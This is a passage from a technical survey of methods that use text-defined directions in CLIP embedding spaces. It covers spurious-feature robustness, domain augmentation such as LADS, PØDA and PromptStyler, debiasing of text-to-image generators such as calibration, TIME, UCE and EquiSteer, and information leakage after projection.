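Lu and colleagues hold that a zero-shot method must not require training, labels or a language model. Yalavarthi and colleagues object that both versions of TIE need additional data to set the size of the shift, and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues point out that TIE's public code takes this size from the target dataset's training images. The correction is fair but minor for TIE\*, which needs only one average per background and no labels. TIE's use of true spurious labels for test images matters more. Its results show what the shift can achieve when the background is known, so only the TIE\* results are comparable with those of label-free methods.

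Hasanebrahimi and colleagues defend DAT by saying that a method is zero-shot if the model never trains on the target data, and that the reference images do not change any weights. They add that competing methods, including one variant of RoboShot, also use outside data. They also say that DAT does not need embeddings from the full training set, although choosing the reference images requires averaging all the available images in each group.

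However, the definition they cite concerns classes the model has not seen. DAT's reference sets contain labelled examples of the classes it must recognise, so "few-shot" would be a more accurate name. Even DAT\* infers only the background and takes the bird's class from the labels. A fair comparison for DAT\* is Zhang and Ré's contrastive adapter, which needs the same kind of labels and did better on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14 (86.9% against 79.8%). The ablations of DAT always keep the text similarity, so it is unclear how well the reference images would do alone.

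Yalavarthi and colleagues say that DIAL needs no additional data. It uses a sparse autoencoder, pretrained on other images, to find features related to the spurious attribute, and projects them out of selected images. It selects an image if it lies closer to another class's centre than to its predicted class's centre, or if most of its neighbours have a different predicted class. Selection requires no labels, but it requires a collection of target images, so DIAL cannot treat a single image on its own. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, DIAL+ reached 69.2% with selection and 51.6% when it treated every image.

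Ye and colleagues set a stricter condition, requiring a zero-shot method to use neither data from the target task nor the name of the spurious feature. Most text-defined directions don't meet it. Lu, Pan and Wang (2025), two of whom had worked on TIE, move toward the same position in *Think Twice*, where they argue that relying on prior knowledge of the spurious correlation limits real-world use. Their method uses CLIP to locate the object in the image and then classifies only that part.

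## Training on image embeddings moved to a described domain

TIE shifts the embedding of every test image, so without labels it has to guess each image's background. The alternative is to shift the embeddings of the training images, whose classes are known, and leave the test images unchanged. Latent augmentation makes new training examples by changing embeddings instead of pictures. With a text description, this can be done for a domain (a kind of image, such as paintings or night scenes) without any images from it. For example, someone with labelled photographs of birds can shift the photographs' embeddings to where paintings of the same birds should lie, keep the labels, and train a classifier on both the original and shifted embeddings.

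### How LADS moves an embedding

Dunlap, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Using Language to Extend to Unseen Domains*, call their method LADS (latent augmentation using domain descriptions). The user supplies labelled images, the class names, and a description of the old and new domains. For each class y, these give a text difference:

$$d_y = t(\text{"a painting of a } y\text{"}) - t(\text{"a photo of a } y\text{"})$$

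A small two-layer network f then learns to turn an image embedding x into a moved embedding f(x), while CLIP's own weights stay fixed. Its training combines two losses. The domain alignment loss for one image is

$$L_{\mathrm{DA}} = 1 - \cos\big(f(x) - x,\; d_y\big)$$

The loss is zero when the image's shift points in exactly the same direction as the text difference. Comparing two differences largely avoids the modality gap. But the loss does not determine how far the embedding should move, as *LanDA* (2024) points out.

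The class consistency loss, L_CC, measures how well the moved embedding retains its class. CLIP's zero-shot classifier, using prompts that contain only the class names, assigns the moved embedding a probability for each class. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.2 gives 1.61. The total loss is αL_DA + (1 − α)L_CC, with α usually 0.5.

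Finally, a linear probe trains on both the original and the moved embeddings. At test time, it classifies ordinary CLIP embeddings without f.

For a dataset with a spurious background, the direction in which f moves an embedding depends on the image. CLIP first predicts whether each training image shows forest or water, and f learns to move the image's embedding toward the other background. This turns embeddings of landbirds in forests into embeddings of landbirds on water without any background labels, although someone still has to suspect that the background is spurious.

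### Why adding the text difference is not enough

Adding the text difference to every image embedding would be simpler, but if the direction is inaccurate, this also changes the class content while the label stays the same. The simpler method would work, and the domain alignment loss alone would be enough, if one direction described the change of domain for all images and texts.

For example, let the two coordinates again stand for the background (positive for water) and the bird (positive for waterbirds). All the training landbirds are on land, at (−1, −0.5), and all the waterbirds are on water, at (1, 0.5). Moving each group by 2 along the first coordinate, toward the other background, produces landbirds on water at (1, −0.5) and waterbirds on land at (−1, 0.5). Across the original and moved embeddings together, the background no longer predicts the class, so the probe has to use the bird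 coordinate.

Now suppose the text direction is (0.8, 0.6), which points partly toward waterbirds. Moving each group by 2.5 along it puts the landbirds at (1, 1) and the waterbirds at (−1, −1). Any linear classifier that labels all four sets correctly must give the bird coordinate a negative weight. One such classifier subtracts the bird coordinate from 0.75 times the background coordinate and labels positive results "waterbird". It makes no mistakes in training but gets both missing groups wrong, giving a real landbird on water, for example, a score of 1.25.

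The class consistency loss counters this by penalising a moved landbird embedding that CLIP classifies as a waterbird. But CLIP's zero-shot classifier may also rely on the background. If so, the loss can penalise an accurate embedding of a landbird on water for the same reason that CLIP misclassifies the real photograph.

### Results on new domains and spurious features

Dunlap and colleagues used CLIP ViT-L/14. CUB-Paintings has photographs of 200 bird species for training and both photographs and paintings for testing. Their version of Waterbirds has no training images of landbirds on water or waterbirds on land, so those two groups are the unseen domain. The table gives accuracy (%) on the original and unseen domains. The row for domain alignment alone is the closest test of simply adding the text difference.

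| Training | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, unseen | CUB, photographs | CUB, paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear probe | 97.8 | 62.3 | 85.9 | 64.3 |
| LADS, domain alignment only | 98.7 | 59.3 | 83.9 | 53.7 |
| LADS, class consistency only | 98.1 | 59.4 | 85.9 | 64.6 |
| LADS, both losses | 98.1 | 71.8 | 86.1 | 66.2 |

With both losses, LADS improves accuracy on the unseen domain without lowering it on the original one. On paintings, accuracy rises by less than two points and is about one point higher than that of a probe whose weights start from the class prompts (65.1%).

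Domain alignment alone lowers accuracy on paintings by more than ten points. Dunlap and colleagues looked up the test image nearest to each moved embedding. It showed the right species 37% of the time with domain alignment alone, compared with 55% with both losses and 73% for unmoved embeddings. On Waterbirds, results with either loss alone had standard deviations of 7 to 9 points between runs. A separate test of different values of α gave 63.8% for domain alignment alone and 67.0% for class consistency alone, so the benefit of combining them is less certain than it appears in the table.

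The Waterbirds figures are also not worst-group accuracies. With the usual group sizes, 78% of the unseen test images show landbirds, so a classifier that always predicts "landbird" would score higher than LADS if every image counts equally.

In Colored MNIST, the training images show even digits in red and odd digits in blue. LADS raised the average accuracy over the original and unseen domains from 69.5% to 87.9%. Dunlap and colleagues left out the class consistency loss here because CLIP recognises handwritten digits poorly. Moving the embeddings often changed the digit they represented, since the nearest test image showed the right digit only 55% of the time. The probe still learned to rely less on colour.

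The zero-shot classifier, which needs no further training, sometimes does better than LADS. On DomainNet, where the training images are sketches and the test also includes clip art, paintings and photographs, it beat LADS on the unseen domains. On OfficeHome, a set of everyday objects in four styles, it scored up to 91.3% on the unseen domains when the training domain was clip art, while LADS scored 88.0%. But for the 28 of 65 classes on which a linear probe did at least as well as the zero-shot classifier in validation, LADS scored 92.3% and the zero-shot classifier at most 91.4%. Users can compare the probe with the zero-shot classifier on images from the original domain.

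### Learning to ignore a feature instead of deleting it

LADS leaves the background in the test embeddings. The probe learns to give it little weight because both classes now occur on both backgrounds. The method requires labelled training images and a new classifier for each task, whereas projection requires neither. However, the embeddings remain intact for other uses, and the labels help the probe retain evidence about the class.

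For a linear classifier, the two approaches are closely related. If x and x + v have the same label for every x, the classifier does best when v has no effect on the differences between class scores. In *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language*, Zeng, Su and colleagues (2025) impose this condition without making new embeddings. Their classifiers score an image against phrases such as "red color" and "round shape", then predict the class from those scores with a linear layer. A penalty discourages weights that let a text difference, such as "a sketch of an apple" minus "a photo of an apple", change the class scores. They generated 200 domain descriptions with GPT-3.5. With one such classifier, the penalty raised accuracy on bird paintings from 56.2% to 59.6% and left accuracy on photographs almost unchanged. An ordinary linear probe still did better on the paintings, at 61.4%, but worse on the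 other three datasets in that comparison.

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, measure how much the missing combinations help, but they create them with images instead of text. They paste each bird onto many random backgrounds and average the resulting embeddings, which mostly cancels out the backgrounds. They then retrain the image encoder to map every version of the bird to that average. On Waterbirds with no minority examples in the downstream training data, a linear probe on the retrained encoder reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.8%, compared with 24.5% on the original encoder. A control trained on the same pasted images with ordinary class labels reached 71.4%, so exposure to the missing combinations accounted for most of the gain, but the training method also mattered. Pasting works only if the spurious feature is separate from the object, so it cannot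 be used for gender in CelebA.

### PØDA: changing the style of early features

A single embedding for the whole image is of little use for segmentation, where a model has to label every pixel. Fahes, Vu and colleagues (2022), in *PØDA*, therefore alter the features after the first layer of the image encoder. These form 256 channels, each a grid of values covering the image. The method treats the mean and standard deviation of each channel as the image's style and replaces them:

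$$f' = \sigma\,\frac{f - \mu(f)}{\sigma(f)} + \mu$$

Here μ(f) and σ(f) are the original values, and μ and σ are the new ones. The altered features pass through the rest of the encoder to give an embedding. Over 100 steps, optimisation adjusts μ and σ to bring this embedding closer to that of a prompt such as "driving at night". Objects keep their positions, so the original pixel labels can still be used to train the segmentation classifier.

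Unlike LADS, PØDA uses the prompt's embedding as its target instead of a difference between prompts, so the target includes the offset between images and text. It also has no loss to preserve the class, but the damage is limited because only μ and σ, 512 numbers in total, can change, and they start from the image's own values. In a test on night scenes, Fahes and colleagues raised the segmentation score from 18.3 to 25.0. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas as a percentage of their union, averaged over the kinds of object. When μ and σ started from 0 and 1 instead, the score fell to 8.6.

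PØDA also works for classification, where it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 linear probe from 28.9% to 30.9% on CUB paintings and from 55.8% to 64.2% on Colored MNIST.

### PromptStyler: training on text alone

*PromptStyler* (Cho, Nam and colleagues, 2023) uses no images or domain descriptions in training. It learns 80 vectors that act as made-up style words in the prompt "a [style] style of a [class]". One loss makes the embeddings of different styles as close to perpendicular as possible. Another keeps each styled prompt's embedding closer to that of its own class name than to those of other classes. The method then trains a linear classifier on the embeddings of prompts for every combination of style and class, and applies it to image embeddings at test time.

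With ResNet-50, PromptStyler averaged 74.7% accuracy over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, compared with 72.3% for the zero-shot prompt "a photo of a [class]". Random style words gave 72.8%, so most of the gain depended on learning the styles. With ViT-L/14, accuracy rose only from 83.0% for zero-shot to 83.9%, and *Text-Driven Causal Representation Learning for Source-Free Domain Generalization* (2025) lists 82.2% for PromptStyler on the same four datasets. On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs, PromptStyler reached 30.5%, compared with 48.0% for a method trained on images from that dataset.

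*Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training* targets a particular shortcut, unlike methods that add random variety. A language model writes separate descriptions of waterbirds, landbirds, landscapes and waterscapes. Joining each bird description to background descriptions then gives equal numbers of captions for every combination of bird and background.

### What later methods changed

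Several later methods try to make the moved examples more varied or realistic. *LARE* (2024) criticises LADS for producing a single point for each image and prompt, and uses regions of the embedding space instead. *UPRE* (2025) similarly criticises PØDA for giving each image a single style. In a rainy night scene, for example, nearby areas may look rainy while distant ones just look dark, so UPRE changes the style of each patch separately. *Style Evolving along Chain-of-Thought for Unknown-Domain Object Detection* (2025) argues that one short prompt misses much of a domain's character, so it builds up the description in steps.

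Others use text only to generate images. *SIDA* (2025) takes the target style from synthetic images, and *Zero Shot Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation by Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) trains on synthetic images in stages, with an intermediate domain between the source and the target. These methods depend more on how the generator draws "night" than on where the text encoder places the word. Generating images also makes errors easier to see. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) moves one component of an embedding to the end of its observed range and turns the result into an image, so a person can check what else changed.

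Among PromptStyler's successors, *BatStyler* (2025) addresses the drop in variety and speed as the number of classes and styles grows. It uses coarser class descriptions and spreads the styles evenly in advance. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026) learns all the styles together instead of one after another. One training loss keeps the styles distinct, and another keeps each styled prompt close to its own style.

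### Descriptions that omit the real change

Suppose a probe is trained to recognise stop signs from daylight photographs, and the user augments their embeddings using the description "a stop sign in the snow". The new photographs to be classified show snow, but they were also taken at night. The probe's score is 0.8 times the evidence from the sign's shape minus 0.5 times the darkness, and a positive score means "stop sign". With shape evidence of 0.5 and darkness of 1, the score is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the probe misses the sign. Augmentation may have trained the probe to ignore snow, but every training example, original or moved, still showed daylight, so training did not correct the weight on darkness.

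Real changes of domain often include differences that the obvious description leaves out. Zeng and colleagues generated captions for the average difference between image embeddings from two domains. When they compared sketches and sculptures with photographs, the captions included words for the background, such as "white", as well as for the style.

Researchers have tested deliberately wrong descriptions to measure how much the right one contributes. On Waterbirds, Dunlap and colleagues replaced the forest and water prompts with "a photo of a {} at disco" and "a photo of a {} at Supreme Court". Accuracy on the unseen domain was 67.8%, compared with 71.8% for the correct prompts and 62.3% for the plain probe. Class consistency alone gave 67.0% in the test of α, so the irrelevant direction may have contributed nothing. Another nonsensical pair gave 56.2%, below the plain probe. In Zeng and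 colleagues' tests on four datasets, descriptions unrelated to the new domain produced between 38% and 58% of the full gain.

Fahes and colleagues compared six relevant prompts for each domain with six irrelevant ones, such as "playful dolphins in the ocean". They also trained a model without text, on features whose channel statistics they had changed with random noise. The table gives segmentation scores, averaged where there are several prompts.

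| New domain | Unadapted | Irrelevant prompts | Random noise | Relevant prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 18.3 | 20.5 | 21.1 | 24.8 |
| Snow | 39.3 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 43.9 |
| Rain | 38.2 | 39.3 | 42.4 | 41.8 |
| Video game | 39.6 | 38.2 | 41.5 | 41.2 |

Relevant prompts always beat irrelevant ones, but random noise did slightly better than relevant prompts for rain and the video game. The description had a large advantage over noise only for night. As with projection, a gain is therefore weak evidence that the description helped unless it also beats such controls.

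Even a correct description can fail if CLIP does not represent the difference between the domains. Dunlap and colleagues trained on handwritten digits from MNIST and tested on photographs of house numbers from SVHN. CLIP could tell which dataset a digit came from only about 20% of the time. LADS raised accuracy on SVHN from 49.6% to 52.0%, while zero-shot prompts that named the domain reached 57.3%. Dunlap and colleagues advise against using LADS when CLIP recognises the domains or the classes very poorly, but checking the domains requires at least a few images from the new domain.

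## Removing bias directions from the text input of image generators

Text-defined directions can also change what an image generator draws. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara et al., 2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts that don't mention gender, and found that only 0.7% of its images for "A photo of a nurse" showed men and only 0.7% of those for "A photo of a technician" showed women. Several methods try to reduce this skew by editing the prompt's embedding before the generator receives it.

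### How a generator reads its prompt

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. It generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it in each of several dozen steps. At every step, a network predicts the noise from the current noisy image and the encoded prompt. A version of CLIP's text encoder encodes the prompt.

A zero-shot classifier needs only one vector per prompt, because it takes a single dot product with the image embedding. CLIP computes this pooled vector from the text encoder's output at the end-of-text token, which summarises the prompt. A generator needs more detail, such as which colour belongs to which object in "a red cube on a blue ball". It therefore receives a separate vector for each token, usually from the encoder's second-to-last layer, as *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes.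 The generator's cross-attention layers compare each region of the image with all the token vectors, and the region draws most of its information from those that match best.

Chuang and colleagues multiply the text embedding by their debiasing matrix before passing it to the generator, but do not specify whether the matrix acts on every token vector. In *FairImagen*, Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025) estimate a projection from pooled vectors and apply it to both the pooled vector and each token vector. This assumes that gender has the same direction in the vector for "photo" as in the vector for "doctor".

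The modality gap is not a problem here because the generator was trained on text embeddings. However, those embeddings all came from real prompts. An edited embedding may resemble none of them, and the generator may then produce an image unrelated to the prompt.

### Balance instead of absence

For image generators, Chuang and colleagues aim to balance the genders instead of eliminating gender information. A bird classifier can ignore the background, but a generator has to give a doctor some appearance even if the prompt contains no trace of gender, and the result could resemble most doctors in its training images. They therefore drop the initial projection P₀ and use only the calibration step, which makes a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" about equally similar to its male and female versions.

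Without P₀, calibration still removes almost as much gender information as projection does. When all the pairs share a difference of length 0.56, calibration at the paper's setting of λ = 500 divides it by about 158. Dropping P₀ mainly preserves information the gender prompts have in common, such as that they describe a photograph of a person, and a generator needs that information.

Fu and colleagues found that removing bias directions can make people look "overly neutral", for instance by giving a man a feminine appearance. They countered this by adding back a varying amount of one group's direction.

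### One matrix for every profession

Users can ask an image generator for anything, whereas a classifier has a fixed list of classes, so Chuang and colleagues tested whether one matrix would work for professions not used to compute it. They got 100 job titles from GPT-4 and randomly split them into 80 for training and 20 for testing. They computed one matrix for gender and another for race from prompts such as "a photo of a female engineer". They then generated 100 images per profession with Stable Diffusion 2.1, using the same random noise with and without the matrix.

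They measured the discrepancy, which is the distance between the observed shares of the groups and equal shares:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{a}\left(r_a - \frac{1}{|A|}\right)^2}$$

Here r is a group's share of the images and |A| is the number of groups. The maximum is 0.71 for two genders and 0.89 for the five racial groups in the test.

| Professions | Labels from | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training | CLIP | 0.472 → 0.395 | 0.485 → 0.434 |
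| 20 test | CLIP | 0.412 → 0.354 | 0.528 → 0.455 |
| 20 test | People | 0.472 → 0.372 | 0.723 → 0.589 |

The matrix reduces gender skew about as much for new professions as for the training ones, but most of the skew remains. For a single profession, a drop in gender discrepancy from 0.412 to 0.354 would mean that the share of images showing the more common gender falls from 79% to 75%. With human labels, the share would fall from 83% to 76%.

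The results also vary greatly between professions. On the test professions, the standard deviation of the gender discrepancy is about 0.25 both before and after treatment, so with 20 professions each average has a standard error of about 0.06, as large as the improvement measured with CLIP. Comparing each profession before and after treatment would be more precise, because both versions started from the same noise, but Chuang and colleagues report only the averages. Some professions improved little or not at all. The treated model still produced no images of women as carpenters, and the race matrix had little effect on images of mathematicians, although "mathematician" was one of the training professions. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to the word's strong association with historical figures.

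CLIP's labels for these images are questionable because it may classify a person as a man for holding a hammer, which is the association under test. The racial discrepancy is much higher with human labels (0.723) than with CLIP's (0.528). The human test used only 25 images per profession, and small samples inflate the discrepancy, but by far too little to explain this difference.

*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) later tested Chuang and colleagues' method on six professions, using a different judge, a classifier trained on FairFace, to label the faces. The discrepancy fell from 0.54 to 0.28 for gender and from 0.21 to 0.14 for race. Chuang and colleagues had rejected that classifier because it performed poorly on generated images. All three judges found an improvement, but its size depends heavily on the judge and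 the professions.

The method can also address bias in backgrounds. Chuang and colleagues used pairs of prompts that place 100 kinds of animal in front of water or land. Stable Diffusion then drew waterbirds on both backgrounds, whereas the untreated model's examples all showed water.

### How much of gender is one direction

For the 80 training professions, the male and female versions of each prompt were still 0.14 apart on average after calibration, so their differences cannot be a single shared vector. On the test professions, the average distance fell from 0.54 to 0.16 for gender and from 0.69 to 0.26 for race.

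The gender figures fit a simple model in which each difference consists of a shared part and a perpendicular part, of length 0.16, that is specific to the profession. The calibration formula then predicts the measured remaining distances of 0.14 for training professions, whose specific parts it shrinks slightly, and 0.16 for new ones, whose specific parts were not used in calibration. In this model, the shared part accounts for over 90% of the squared length of the difference. The figures would also fit several shared directions, such as one for manual trades and another for office jobs, because the matrix removes any direction that many pairs have in common.

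One shared direction is therefore a good approximation in the text embeddings, but removing it changes the images much less than the embeddings. On the test professions, the distance between the male and female prompts fell by about 70%, while the gender discrepancy in the images, measured with CLIP, fell by only 14%. The part of the gender difference that is specific to each profession may affect the images more than its length suggests. The generator may also have learned to draw men for the word "carpenter", even if the word's vector has no component along the gender direction. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) supports a broader version of this explanation, reporting that subtle changes of wording greatly amplify bias. It concludes that debiasing has to address more than explicit demographic terms.

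### Editing the weights that read the prompt

One can also change the generator's weights instead of the text embeddings. In a cross-attention layer, matrices convert each token vector c into keys and values. If W is one of these matrices, multiplying every token vector by a debiasing matrix M has the same effect as replacing W with WM, since W(Mc) = (WM)c.

TIME, which Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov introduced in 2023, changes W for particular words instead. To make "a developer" produce more women, the user supplies that prompt and "a female developer". Let cᵢ be a token's vector in the original prompt and cᵢ* the same token's vector in the second one. TIME finds the new matrix W′ that minimises

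$$\sum_i \|W' c_i - W c_i^{*}\|^2 + \lambda\|W' - W\|^2$$

The sum makes the generator read "developer" as it previously read the word in "a female developer", and the other term limits the change to W. As with the calibration loss, setting the derivative to zero gives an exact solution:

$$W' = \left(\lambda W + \sum_i W c_i^{*} c_i^{\top}\right)\left(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i c_i^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

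A large λ leaves W almost unchanged, and a small λ would make nearly every generated developer a woman, so a balance of men and women requires a value in between.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), by Gandikota and colleagues, adds a list of concepts whose outputs should stay the same and moves each edited word along several attribute directions in chosen proportions. Korada, Lolla and Biswas (2025) point out in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that TIME can edit only attributes with two values, while UCE can balance several attributes at once. Both methods require the user to list the attributes in advance.

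UCE has done poorly on gender in later comparisons. Gaintseva and colleagues measured the average distance between one gender's share and one half, which was 0.403 for untreated Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.400 with UCE. In Kim and colleagues' test on version 2.1, UCE raised the gender discrepancy from 0.54 to 0.59 but lowered the race discrepancy from 0.21 to 0.16. UCE's effect on how well images match their prompts also varied between the two comparisons. The CLIP score, which is 100 times the cosine between the prompt and image embeddings, fell from 26.4 to 18.1 in one but only from 29.9 to 29.4 in the other, so the implementations probably differed.

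### When the prompt states a gender

As in image search, a debiasing matrix can remove a gender the user asked for. Lian and colleagues measured this effect on Stable Diffusion 2.1 while testing their closed-form method, which keeps part of the attribute. For neutral prompts, they generated 100 images for each of 34 occupations and used BLIP-2, an image-text model, to label gender. People also labelled the images for the five most skewed occupations. For prompts that state a gender, people checked 500 images from the five prompts with the lowest CLIP scores.

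| Treatment | Gender discrepancy, 34 occupations | Gender discrepancy, 5 most skewed | Stated gender shown (%) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.479 | 0.586 | 75.4 | 32.8 |
| Projection | 0.396 | 0.284 | 53.4 | 19.7 |
| Calibrated projection | 0.415 | 0.292 | 56.6 | 20.7 |
| Closed-form method | 0.397 | 0.288 | 74.6 | 24.2 |

The three treatments reduce the skew about equally, but after projection the generator draws the requested gender only slightly more often than chance. The closed-form method avoids this because it keeps roughly 40% of each prompt's attribute component. If that component has length 0.1 for "a doctor" and 0.4 for "a male doctor", the method leaves about 0.04 and 0.16, so "a male doctor" still contains more gender information than "a doctor" did before treatment.

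The low CLIP scores suggest that the images lost much more than gender. For calibrated projection, the likely cause is P₀. Lian and colleagues describe it as an extension of projection, so they probably kept P₀, although Chuang and colleagues drop P₀ for image generation. When Kim and colleagues tested that method, the CLIP score fell only from 29.9 to 28.2, although their prompts did not state a gender. The 8.6-point fall for the closed-form method is harder to explain, since that method is designed to keep each embedding close to the original.

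The results also look much better with the human labels than with BLIP-2's. After treatment, the five most skewed occupations have a lower discrepancy than all 34 together. Either BLIP-2 and the human judges disagree about many images, or the treatments help most where the skew is greatest, which would contrast with Chuang and colleagues' failure on carpenters.

### Choosing an attribute for each image

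Other methods choose a gender at random for each image and push the generator toward it. This balances the set of images even if every prompt embedding is strongly gendered.

*Embedding Arithmetic* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) removes bias from the text input by adding a vector to the prompt's embedding. The vector for "female" is the average difference between the embeddings of female and neutral prompts across ten professions. The vectors also worked on two professions not used to compute them. With the generator FLUX.1-dev, carpenters became women at a strength of about 0.75, while nurses became men only at about 1.5. A direction can therefore apply to many professions, but the strength needed varies. Above a strength of 3, the people in the images looked much less like members of the profession.

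Inserting "male" or "female" into the prompt at random would achieve much the same result as editing vectors. Fu and colleagues include this as a baseline, with evenly assigned groups, and treat it as an upper bound on what debiasing can achieve. However, editing vectors offers finer control over the strength of the change and doesn't require finding the right place in the sentence for the extra word.

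Gaintseva and colleagues edit later, in the outputs of the cross-attention layers. Their method, EquiSteer, uses contrasting prompts to compute a steering vector for each attribute value at each layer and denoising step. It projects out all the attribute directions, so that the old gender, for example, does not mix with the new one, and then adds the vector for the chosen value. It scales that vector to match the strength found in the generator when a prompt states the value explicitly.

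EquiSteer uses a gate to avoid steering images whose prompts already state a gender. At the start of generation, it takes the dot product of each image region's activation with each steering vector and keeps the highest value. If this value is above a threshold, EquiSteer does not steer the image. The threshold is halfway between the average for prompts that state the attribute and the average for prompts that do not. The table shows how much each component contributes on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

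| Components | Distance from equal shares, neutral prompts | "Female" followed (%) | "Male" followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding only | 0.165 | 98 | 88 |
| Adding and removing | 0.095 | 89 | 73 |
| Adding, removing and gate | 0.051 | 99 | almost 100 |

Removing the old attribute improves the balance but overrides many explicit requests, which the gate restores. The gate also improves the balance on neutral prompts, which is surprising because it can only switch the treatment off. EquiSteer reduced the distance from 0.403 to 0.051, compared with 0.167 for the best earlier methods in the test, and raised the share of men among nurses from 0.7% to 43.2%. The average CLIP score barely changed.

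Kim and colleagues adjust the prompt embedding as the image is generated. At selected steps, their method predicts the finished image and uses CLIP to compare the prediction with a target such as "a male person" and its opposite, "a female person". It then changes the embedding to bring the image closer to the target. Other terms in the loss keep the image similar to the original prompt and the embedding close to its starting point. The method corrects for the generator's own associations because its feedback comes from the emerging image instead of from text alone.

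On six professions, this method reduced the gender discrepancy from 0.54 to 0.13 and the race discrepancy from 0.21 to 0.09, compared with 0.28 and 0.14 for Chuang and colleagues' matrix. In an ablation, a single early adjustment only reduced the gender discrepancy from 0.41 to 0.40, while repeated adjustments alone reduced it to 0.14. The method needs extra computation for every image because it has to decode the unfinished picture and calculate gradients.

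### Historical scenes and groups of people

Balance is the wrong goal when the facts determine who should appear in an image. In February 2024, Google suspended the generation of images of people in its Gemini chatbot after users received pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Any method that balances every prompt can produce the same error, although Gemini's failure did not come from removing directions in an embedding space. For example, if the prompt were the signing of the American Declaration of Independence, such a method would aim to make half the signatories women.

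A gate like EquiSteer's only partly solves this problem, because its threshold separates prompts that state an attribute from prompts that do not, and a historical prompt usually implies the attribute without stating it. The activations may still indicate that the generator will draw only men, but they may look much the same for "a CEO", where the method is supposed to intervene. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowledge about the world that a gender direction does not contain.

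Scenes with several people pose another problem, because one edit to the prompt affects everyone in the picture. Adding the vector for "male" to "a group of nurses" tends to turn the whole group into men, so the collection of images may become more balanced even as the people within each image become more alike. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, found that their earlier method made the people within an image less diverse than the untreated model did. Their new method locates each person partway through generation, chooses a gender and race for each, and applies the corresponding vector only in that person's part of the image.

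### Generators with other text encoders

Chuang and colleagues used a generator that encoded its text with CLIP. Newer generators often use several text encoders or a large language model. FLUX.1-dev, for example, receives a pooled CLIP vector, which influences the whole image, and a sequence of token vectors from T5, a language model trained only on text.

Text-defined directions can in principle be used with encoders trained only on text. Text and images do not need to share a space, because the generator learns to turn the text vectors into images. However, the argument that CLIP's training makes features roughly additive does not apply to these encoders.

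The evidence on FLUX is mixed. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön reversed the gender of carpenters and nurses by changing only the pooled CLIP vector and leaving the T5 vectors alone. But in their later comparison on scenes with several people, they describe the results of FairImagen's projection as statistically indistinguishable from those of untreated FLUX. The results may differ because adding a strong signal to one input can outweigh the other, whereas deleting gender from one input leaves any gender information in the other.

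Generators that read prompts with a language model may need debiasing more than older designs. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An et al., 2025) compared four of these generators, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, with four older ones on 1,024 prompts. The language-model generators' images were more demographically skewed at every level of prompt complexity, although they matched the prompts better. Stating one attribute in a prompt increased the skew in others. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. A method that balances gender by adding "female" could therefore make the images less racially diverse.

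Part of the skew comes from the system prompt, a fixed instruction on how the language model should interpret the user's request. When Park and colleagues removed it, the embeddings of neutral prompts became less strongly associated with gender. Their remedy changes the instruction rather than the embeddings. The generator's own language model writes a new instruction for each request, calling for diversity only in attributes the user left open. This reduced the skew at every level of complexity, and Qwen-Image's score on a prompt-following test hardly changed (0.877 to 0.874).

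EquiSteer provides the best evidence that directions still work in generators whose text encoder is a language model. SANA, one such generator, had an average distance from equal gender shares of 0.473, meaning about 97% of the images for a typical profession showed one gender. With EquiSteer, Gaintseva and colleagues reduced this distance to 0.097, the distance for race from 0.178 to 0.039, and the distance for age from 0.387 to 0.060. The improvement for gender was smaller on prompts with several people or objects (0.295 to 0.155), probably because EquiSteer's gate makes one decision for the whole image. The directions come from contrasting prompts, but they lie in the generator's cross-attention outputs, so the result does not show that removing directions from the language model's own embeddings would work as well.

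## What information remains after removal

Projecting out a phrase sets an embedding's similarity to that phrase to zero, but the feature may still be easy to recover. Leakage is information about a feature that someone can still extract from the embeddings after removal. Whether it matters depends on what "removed" means, and papers use the word for at least four different claims:

- The embeddings have zero similarity to the phrase.
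- No linear probe can recover the feature from them.
- No nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can recover it.
- The model's predictions no longer depend on it.

Projection guarantees only that image embeddings have zero similarity to the text direction. Suppose images with and without water differ on average by (0.3, 0.4), and the text direction for water is (1, 0). Projection sets the first coordinate to zero, which reduces the length of the average difference from 0.5 to 0.4, so 80% of it remains. If the two groups are equally large and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both coordinates, a linear probe would identify the background in 99.4% of images before projection and 97.7% after it. The cosine between the text direction and the true difference is 0.6 in this example, but even a cosine of 0.9 would leave 44% of the difference.

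### Recovering gender from word vectors

Researchers first found this problem in word vectors. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined vectors from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had projected out gender. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" before the projection and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", excluding words that are gendered by definition. Clustering the projected vectors without labels produced two groups that matched the original leaning for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% for the original vectors. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original leaning correctly for 88.9% of 4,000 other words, down from 98.3% before the projection.

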